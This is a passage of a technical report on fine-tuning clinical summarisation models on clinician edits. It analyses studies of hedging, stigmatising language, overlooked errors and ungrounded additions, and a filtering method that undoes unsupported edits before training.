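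A summariser can't always learn from even a plain factual correction. Clinicians complained that the software misrecognised the names of less common drugs. If the wrong name is already in the transcript, the summariser copied its source correctly, and the mistake has to be fixed in the speech recognition. Other details are missing because nobody said them aloud. When a patient points to a rash, the recording doesn't capture where it is, so some clinicians have started to say "on your right arm" aloud to get the location into the recording.

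Editors can also make the same change for different reasons, such as when they make a diagnosis less definite. A primary care clinician said that adding "likely" to "neuropathy due to diabetes" is necessary because there are always other possible causes. A subspecialist described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently. A third clinician had said "possibly" during the visit, but the software wrote a definite statement.

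In the last case, the model could learn to preserve a doubt that is in the transcript. It would learn a general rule about causes from the first clinician's edits, and could learn from the subspecialist's edits to hedge for legal reasons even when the evidence is strong. All three cases would produce much the same edit pair. Asking the editor one short question during editing might distinguish them, but it would take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

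### Counting changes across tens of thousands of notes

Larger studies can show how common a change is, if software can recognise it. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted hedges (words such as "likely" and "may") in 62,811 pairs of drafted and final sections. They compiled a list of 536 terms and labelled each as adding certainty, adding uncertainty or being neutral. They then matched similar sentences in the two versions and compared the words clinicians took out with the words they put in their place.

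Editing increased the number of hedges in the replaced text from 6,990 to 10,381. Replacements involved terms that bear on certainty in 6,568 sections, of which 52% became less certain and 38% became more certain. The most common single substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly", made 71 times.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to move drafts towards greater uncertainty. But the replaced passages also grew from an average of 3.8 words to 5.45 across all sections, so hedges rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The researchers counted terms from a list with 386 for uncertainty and 46 for certainty, so longer text will tend to score as less certain. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. The interviews are better evidence than these counts that clinicians hedge on purpose.

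Most of the edits fell outside the comparison, because clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences and inserted 165,939 but revised only 52,542 in a way that left them recognisable. (A heavily rewritten sentence counts as one dropped and one inserted.) Editors changed far less in the clinical notes that Yao and colleagues used, about 6% of tokens. SALT's alignment would probably mislabel many words where the editing is as heavy as it was here.

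Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, looked for everyday expressions that clinicians had replaced with technical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension". They analysed 71,173 pairs of sections by 241 clinicians, using a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of terms. They counted a replacement when an everyday term had disappeared from a section and its technical equivalent had newly appeared.

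They found 7,576 replacements, in 5.8% of the sections. These account for only about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Many of the matches hardly count as technical language. "Treatment" replaced "therapy" in 99 sections and "drug" replaced "medication" in 96, while "hypertension" replaced "high blood pressure" in 10. Over the whole collection, clinicians cut everyday terms by 28.1% and technical terms by 29.1%, so by this measure editing did not make the notes more technical.

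Some of that fall may come from sections that clinicians discarded whole. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues started with 98,331 drafted sections from the same health system and excluded 32,034 because the final text was empty. The average length of the rest hardly changed, from 205 words to 210. A clinician may discard a section because the draft is useless or because they don't need it, and either way there is no corrected text to train on.

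Clinicians also differed greatly in how much they edited. Cho and colleagues divided 207 of them into three groups. The largest group, 175 clinicians, reduced the number of everyday terms by an average of 16.5 per section. Another 28 reduced it by 133, probably by restructuring the whole draft, and 4 accepted drafts with almost no change. If they all wrote equally many sections, the 28 heavy editors would account for more than half of the total reduction. Training a model to lower the average amount of editing would then fit it largely to their habits.

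### Are edited summaries as good as summaries written from scratch?

None of these studies measured whether editing improved the notes. The 2022 experiment by Lai and colleagues measured this for ordinary summaries. Its 72 participants, who had experience in writing, journalism or communication, each summarised ten texts, either Reddit posts or British news articles. A third wrote from scratch, a third edited drafts by the PEGASUS model, and a third edited the reference summaries that came with the texts. The editors weren't told whether a person or a machine had written the summaries they were given. A separate group of 113 people then rated the finished summaries from 1 to 7.

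| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of edited summaries against their drafts | Higher | Higher |
| Quality of edited summaries against summaries from scratch | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance (p = 0.08) |
| Time to edit a PEGASUS draft against writing from scratch | No clear difference | Shorter, but possibly by chance (p = 0.11) |
| Time to edit a reference against writing from scratch | Longer | No clear difference |

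Editing improved the drafts on both datasets, but summaries that people wrote from scratch received the highest ratings. For the news articles, these summaries were significantly more accurate than edited references and covered significantly more of the important information than edited PEGASUS drafts. A draft seems to influence what the editor thinks belongs in a summary. One participant said they deferred to the information in the summaries provided, changing a few things but adding nothing major.

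These results support training on edit pairs as preferences, since raters agreed that the edited summary was usually better than the draft. They give less support for using the edited summary as a target, because SFT would teach the model to write summaries worse than a person could write alone. However, edited drafts, like Scheurer and colleagues' refinements, may be easier for a model to imitate. PEGASUS is also weak by current standards. If a current model's draft is better than what most people would write unaided, correcting it may well produce a better summary than starting from scratch.

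Lai and colleagues also found that the amount of editing was only weakly related to the quality of the draft. The rank correlation was −0.05 for Reddit posts and −0.2 for news, where −1 would mean that worse drafts always received more editing. Some participants rewrote good drafts to suit their own style, and others barely edited poor ones. When people differ this much, the amount of editing on a single draft is a poor measure of its quality, and a model of how much people edit would need many edits from each person to separate their habits from the quality of the drafts.

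### What does it mean when an editor leaves text alone?

SALT and CIPHER both treat text that the editor leaves alone as approved, but the edits don't show whether the editor checked that text and agreed with it or skimmed past it.

In one example from Lai and colleagues, an unsupported claim survived editing. A news article reported that Barcelona had signed the footballer Paulinho, but the text that participants saw did not mention a fee. The PEGASUS summary said that the club had signed him "for an undisclosed fee", and the edited version kept the phrase. (The labels on the two versions seem to have been swapped, but the phrase is in both.) Another summary of the same article, apparently the journalist's own, gives the fee as 40 million euros. The editor couldn't have known this from the text, but could have noticed that the text didn't mention a fee. The phrase is common in football reports,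 which makes it easy to overlook. Another participant said that the provided summary "clouded my memory of what information the passage had actually provided".

Human review catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original rate. These were transcription errors, which often produce odd words that are easy to notice. A summariser's mistakes are more likely to be fluent, so an editor might miss a larger share of them.

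The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. This fits the lower coverage of the edited PEGASUS drafts. It also means that counting edits will underestimate omissions. A doctor who reads "Gemfibrozil 60 mg" may question the dose, but if the note doesn't mention the drug, nothing on the page reminds her of it.

Text can also stay unchanged because there was nothing wrong with it. Zhou and colleagues studied stigmatising language by searching 66,297 pairs of drafted and final sections for 251 terms that can cast patients in a bad light. Of the 14,207 drafted sections with at least one such term, only 23.2% lost any of them in editing. Most of these words probably needed no correction. "Control" made up about a third of all matches and often refers to something like blood pressure, while "failure" was also common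 and could be part of "heart failure". The 23.2% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors clinicians overlook.

The same study shows that an edit isn't always an improvement. Clinicians removed 4,014 of the listed terms and added 7,253. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they also added "unreliable" and "poor historian", a term for a patient who gives a confused account of their illness. Such descriptions may sometimes be medically relevant, but a model trained on these pairs would learn to prefer the harsher wording, because every method assumes that the clinician's version is better.

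### How overlooked errors affect training

The damage that an overlooked error does depends on how the model uses the edits. Suppose a summariser always writes the same wrong word in a certain situation, and editors replace it with the right word a share $r$ of the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the retrained model gives to the wrong word, and $1-p$ the probability of the right one. The average SFT loss for that word is then

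$$-r\log(1-p) - (1-r)\log p$$

This loss is lowest at $p = 1-r$, so the model learns to make the error about as often as editors miss it. The wrong word ends up with a probability of 0.2 if editors catch it 80% of the time, and 0.7 if they catch it 30% of the time. In the second case, a model that always picks the most probable word will keep making the mistake. When all words have equal weight, SALT's extra loss on the drafts is lowest at the same $p$, because it penalises the wrong word when editors catch it and rewards the word when they don't.

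DPO is less exposed to this problem. An error that the editor overlooked is in both the draft and the edited summary, so it has little or no effect on the loss. The model learns about an error only from the cases that editors caught, so even one they rarely notice should become less likely. This favours using edits as preferences where editors are hurried. But it assumes that DPO works as intended, which it often didn't in experiments, and adding an SFT term to stabilise it would bring back some of the problem.

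Training on edits can't teach a summariser to avoid errors that editors never notice. It therefore helps most where people are already good at checking summaries, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that people tend to miss. Editors may also become less careful as the drafts improve. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, which is about replies to patients rather than summaries, the researcher Bitterman warns that clinicians who rely more on language models could miss errors that harm patients. If editors do become less careful, they will make fewer edits even though the notes are no more accurate. To tell whether a drop in edits reflects better drafts or less careful editing, a hospital would have to check a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

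What gets corrected also depends on who is editing. A clinician who was at the visit can compare the draft note with her memory, while someone who has only the note can spot a contradiction but not a plausible wrong dose. Background knowledge also helps. In a study by Lai and colleagues, half of the participants who summarised news said they lacked context for the articles, compared with 8% of those who summarised Reddit posts.

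Preference labels share much of this weakness, because an annotator who doesn't notice an error can't mark a summary down for it. Even the crowd workers who built the DeFacto dataset, and were hired specifically to find errors, missed many.

Comparing two summaries has one advantage over editing a single draft, which is that the annotator can see where they disagree. If one gives the dose as 60 mg and the other as 600 mg, the annotator knows to check the dose. This doesn't help when both summaries contain the same error, which is likely if the same model wrote them from the same faulty transcript.

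## Does training on raw edits teach a model to add unsupported facts?

Editors overlook some errors, but they also add true facts that were not in the model's input. Suppose a model summarises a hospital stay from the notes in the patient's record, and its draft correctly reports pneumonia treated with antibiotics. The doctor adds "Potassium 3.1 at discharge", a low result that she has just read on the laboratory system and that does not appear in the notes. Her edit improves the summary, but training on it rewards the model for writing a blood result that it was not given.

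Jeong and colleagues define an ungrounded edit as any change to clinical content that the source given to the model doesn't support, whether or not the change is correct. Their simulated edits made models' summaries less faithful to their sources.

### Why a true addition can teach a model to invent

SFT teaches a model to repeat an error about as often as editors miss it, and to make an addition about as often as editors make it. If doctors add a discharge potassium to 60% of such summaries, and nothing in the notes indicates which ones, the model learns to start this sentence with a probability of about 60%. After writing "Potassium", it has to give a figure, and its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each figure matches how often doctors write it. A model that always picks the most probable token will therefore add the sentence every time and give all these patients the same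 common figure, whatever their actual potassium was. An editor may not question the figure, because it looks plausible.

Related evidence comes from models that answer questions from memory. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. A summariser differs from these models because it should take its facts from the source rather than from memory.

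Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a closer test in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. In 100 doctor-written summaries, two medical students marked the statements that the accompanying notes didn't support, and the researchers removed or replaced them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 averaged 2.60 unsupported or wrong statements per summary after training on the original 100 summaries, and 1.55 after training on the cleaned ones. It left out about as many key facts either way (3.77 and 3.73). The students checked only 20 summaries from each model, and the counts varied a lot between summaries, so the improvement could partly be chance.

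The same study used the summaries as examples in a prompt for GPT-4. GPT-4 produced 0.70 such statements per output with five original summaries, 0.40 with five cleaned ones, and 0.45 with no examples. These differences are small, but they suggest that a system that learns from edits without retraining could have the same problem.

Hegselmann and colleagues stress that the doctors had usually not made mistakes. A doctor may include something that nobody documented, that is in another part of the record, or that changed just before the patient left.

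### How often do clinicians add such facts?

Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes from a commercial documentation product contain at least one ungrounded edit. They had access to 30,000 notes, from more than 50 specialties, that clinicians at several US institutions had edited between 2023 and 2026. The product drafts notes from recorded visits, like the software in the studies of what clinicians change.

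A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing ungrounded edits. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and judged that the model was right in 80% of cases. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimated 45.6% of notes with ungrounded edits. Because the review covered only 20 notes, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 52%, even if the reviewer made no mistakes. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes the model didn't flag, and counting them would raise it.

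The estimate covers only the assessment and plan, the section where clinicians interpret findings and decide what to do next. They may well add more unspoken judgements there than in a list of medications. The figure is also a share of notes, so it doesn't mean that 45% of edits were ungrounded.

### Sorting edits one at a time

A single note can contain both useful and harmful edits, so the researchers first divide the changes into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change a clinician made for one reason. If a doctor replaces "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" and turns the paragraph into bullet points, she has made two atomic edits, even though both affect the same sentence.

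They then classify each atomic edit in three ways:

- **Clinical or non-clinical.** A clinical edit changes the medical content. It may correct an error, add something missing, cut inessential detail, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the format, organisation or style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded.** This applies only to clinical edits. Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" is grounded if the notes name the drug.
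- **General or personal.** Most clinicians would make a general edit (the paper calls it "global"), while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits.

Personal edits are mostly about style, but some affect the clinical content. For example, two doctors may disagree about how much detail to include or how firmly to state a diagnosis.

### Simulating the edits

The notes from the commercial product are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a dataset for their experiments from 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records. The task was to use all the earlier notes in the record to write the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay.

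Three open models wrote the drafts: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). GPT-5.5, rather than a clinician, then edited them in two steps. It first changed the draft's clinical content to match the summary that the patient's own clinician had written, keeping the draft's wording and structure where it could. It then changed the style to match that summary too. Every added fact therefore came from a real clinician.

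Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and found all 25 coherent and professionally written. They judged that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary and the other four didn't change the clinical content. This is reassuring about the quality of the text, but under the instructions, reviewers could call an edit "reasonable" even if they wouldn't make it themselves.

The amount of editing was probably unrealistic. Qwen's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305, and Gemma's from 192 to 369. A busy doctor probably wouldn't add 200 words to a 100-word draft. The edited summaries are closer to imitation edits, except that GPT-5.5 kept some of the draft's wording.

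### Putting the draft's words back

The filter undoes unwanted edits and keeps the rest. GPT-5.5 reads the draft, the edited summary and the source notes, lists the atomic edits and labels each one. To undo an edit, it deletes the words the editor added, restores the words she deleted, or puts back the draft's wording. It also repairs any broken sentences. The resulting text is the target for SFT.

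The researchers tried two versions. The grounded filter undoes only ungrounded clinical edits. The stricter filter also undoes personal edits.

In an invented example, the notes mention vancomycin but give no potassium result. The draft reads "The patient was treated with antibiotics for pneumonia." The edited summary reads "Pt treated with vancomycin for pneumonia. Potassium 3.1 at discharge."

| Edit | Labels | Grounded filter | Stricter filter |
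|---|---|---|---|
| "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Clinical, grounded, general | Keep | Keep |
| "The patient was" becomes "Pt" | Non-clinical, personal | Keep | Undo |
| Potassium result added | Clinical, ungrounded, general | Undo | Undo |

The grounded filter produces "Pt treated with vancomycin for pneumonia," and the stricter filter produces "The patient was treated with vancomycin for pneumonia." Both keep the correction the model could have made from its source.

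Undoing a replacement is riskier than undoing an addition. Suppose the draft contained an invented "Potassium 4.1" and the doctor corrected it to 3.1. The notes don't support her figure, so the filter could restore the invented one and train the model on its own mistake. A better target would omit both figures. The tagging model might avoid the problem by treating the change as two edits, a grounded deletion and an ungrounded addition, but the paper doesn't report how often this works.

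The filter can also restore a mistake from the source, such as a drug name mistranscribed by speech recognition, because the transcript supports the wrong name.

### What happened after training

Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own edited drafts and tested it on new admissions. They measured how closely its summaries matched clinicians' summaries using MEDCON, which compares the medical concepts in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinicians in an earlier study had found some claims in these reference summaries unsupported, so the team removed those claims to avoid rewarding unsupported facts.

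Training on raw edits raised MEDCON by 0.130 for Gemma, 0.127 for Qwen and 0.073 for Llama, but the summaries became less faithful to the notes. Scores on a five-point accuracy scale fell by 0.18 points for Gemma, 1.45 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. Two other measures of faithfulness also fell for all three models.

The table shows how the grounded filter changed the results for two of the models.

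| Model and training | MEDCON | Claims that the notes support | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 0.229 | 86.4% | 2.32 | 193 |
| Gemma, raw edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 2.14 | 351 |
| Gemma, grounded filter | 0.355 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 295 |
| Qwen, none | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 | 109 |
| Qwen, raw edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 | 280 |
| Qwen, grounded filter | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 | 220 |

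Filtering kept almost all of the gain in MEDCON and nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. Gemma became more accurate than it was before training. A developer who looked only at MEDCON would have chosen the raw edits for both models, because training on them produced slightly higher scores.

The summaries also became much longer. This probably explains part of the rise in MEDCON, since a longer summary can include more of what the clinician mentioned. The original prompt asked for a concise summary, and the researchers didn't test whether asking the untrained models for more detail would have a similar effect.

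Length matters for faithfulness too, because the table gives the share of supported claims, not the number of unsupported ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, Qwen's filtered version wrote more than twice as much unsupported text per summary as the untrained model, and the version trained on raw edits wrote about six times as much. The filtered summaries also covered far more of the clinicians' content, which may make up for the added errors, but a doctor would still have more unsupported claims to find.

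Qwen and Llama got their best faithfulness scores with the stricter filter, but both models gained less on measures of similarity to the clinicians' summaries. Some edits that GPT-5.5 had labelled personal may have contained useful medical detail.

To test whether the ungrounded edits were really responsible for the damage, the researchers undid different shares of them in Qwen's training data.

| Ungrounded edits undone | MEDCON | Claims that the notes support | Accuracy, 1 to 5 |
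|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 78.3% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 82.8% | 2.72 |
| 100% | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

This is the best evidence in the study for the proposed cause. Faithfulness improved at every step, while MEDCON hardly changed. Jeong and colleagues take this steady improvement to mean that filtering helps even when the tagging model misses some ungrounded edits. That's true, but nearly half of the recovery in accuracy came from the last quarter of the edits, so a filter that misses one ungrounded edit in four would leave much of the damage.

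The problem also occurs without edits. When the researchers trained the models directly on the clinicians' own summaries, all three models became less faithful on all three measures. The problem depends on whether the target contains facts that the source lacks, regardless of who wrote it or how.

### Did experts see the same difference?

Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries of 10 admissions with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. They judged only how well the notes supported each summary, and three of them rated every comparison.

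| Training | Better supported than the untrained model's summary | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Grounded filter | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Stricter filter | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The untrained model's summaries were better supported than the raw-edit model's in eight of the 10 admissions, which agrees with the automatic scores. However, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The results for the stricter filter are harder to interpret because it had the most wins of the three, but its summaries were less well supported than the untrained model's in four of the 10 admissions.

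### Can a model tell which edits are grounded?

The method depends on the tagging model's labels, which the researchers compared with clinicians' judgements.

| Distinction | GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians | Clinicians all agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded (Gemma's drafts) | 78% | 63% |
| General or personal | 52% | 64% |

The last row is no better than chance, because GPT-5.5 had labelled about half of the 25 edits in this sample as general and half as personal. The sample was chosen to include many unusual combinations, such as non-clinical edits that most clinicians would make, so the labels may be more reliable on the full dataset. Still, this result gives little reason to trust the stricter filter. A company that wants to separate personal style from general corrections could instead check whether different clinicians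 make the same change, which requires edits from many users.

The labels for groundedness are more useful, but clinicians also find this distinction difficult. The comparison used judgements from *VeriFact*, for which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians check each of 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' records. When at least one clinician thought the record addressed a statement but didn't fully support it, overall agreement was only 31% to 34%, close to chance. The researchers settled the final labels by majority vote and, where necessary, discussion.

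Checking by hand is also slow. The clinicians in that study spent 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. Jeong and colleagues' dataset has 126,503 atomic edits to Llama's drafts alone. At the same pace, one person would need more than 5,000 hours to check each edit once, so a dataset this large needs some automatic tagging.

Automatic checking may work less well on edited text than on drafts. Chung and colleagues built a checker whose labels matched clinicians' labels on 88.8% of short claims from machine-written summaries. The match was only 79.2% on claims from human-written summaries, even with just two possible labels. They expect the checker's accuracy to fall when people edit machine-written drafts, because people add information from outside the record.

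GPT-5.5 also had an unusual advantage in this experiment because it was labelling its own edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, the gains in MEDCON were about the same, but the filter restored less of the lost accuracy. Qwen scored 2.85 for accuracy with Opus's filter, 3.32 with GPT-5.5's and 1.94 with none. Opus may be worse at this task, but its result could be a better guide to how a filter would perform on edits by real clinicians.

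### Is the problem as bad with real edits?

The simulated data probably contains more ungrounded edits than a product would collect. GPT-5.5 made about 25 atomic edits to each of Llama's drafts, and the tagging model labelled 28% of them ungrounded, or about seven per summary. The researchers estimate that more than half of the notes in the commercial product had no ungrounded edits.

Part of the excess comes from gaps in MIMIC-III. The collection has notes from intensive care and reports on scans and heart tests, but Chung and colleagues point out that it lacks notes from other hospital units and from outpatient clinics. The clinician who wrote the original summary could read those notes and talk to the patient. Some facts that count as ungrounded here would count as grounded if a hospital gave its model the whole record.

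Real edits could still do considerable harm. After the researchers undid 75% of the ungrounded edits, Qwen's training data had perhaps one or two left per summary, if the proportion was similar to Llama's. Qwen was still 0.67 points less accurate after training on this data than before. This suggests that even a few ungrounded edits per summary can reduce accuracy, although one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model can't show how many are too many.

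### Would other training methods avoid it?

Jeong and colleagues criticise Yao and colleagues for treating all clinician edits as sound supervision. The criticism fairly describes SALT, which raises the probability of every word the editor added. But Yao and colleagues had warned that error corrections need to be separated from personal preferences, much as this report separates general from personal edits. Their warning doesn't cover correct additions that most doctors would make but the transcript doesn't support.

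Their results also can't show whether SALT made this problem worse. Their automatic scores are higher when a summary is closer to the edited version, and their measure of repeated mistakes counts any word the editor added as desirable. A model that invented a potassium result could get credit for mentioning potassium, even if the figure was wrong.

The experiments with filtered edits used only SFT, but preference training would probably have the same weakness. Errors that editors overlook affect DPO less than SFT, because they appear in both the original and the edited summary. An unsupported addition appears only in the edited summary, so DPO would train the model to prefer adding a potassium result over ending the summary. Filtering should also help with DPO, since it removes the addition from the preferred text.

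Training a model to reduce the amount of editing could be worse still. If the draft doesn't mention potassium, the doctor has to insert four words, "Potassium 3.1 at discharge." If the draft invents "Potassium 4.1 at discharge", she has to change only one word, and she changes none if she doesn't notice the error. A draft that left a blank for the figure would save her almost as much typing without putting a false result in the record. Developers could use ungrounded edits to learn where such blanks belong, or which laboratory data the model should receive.
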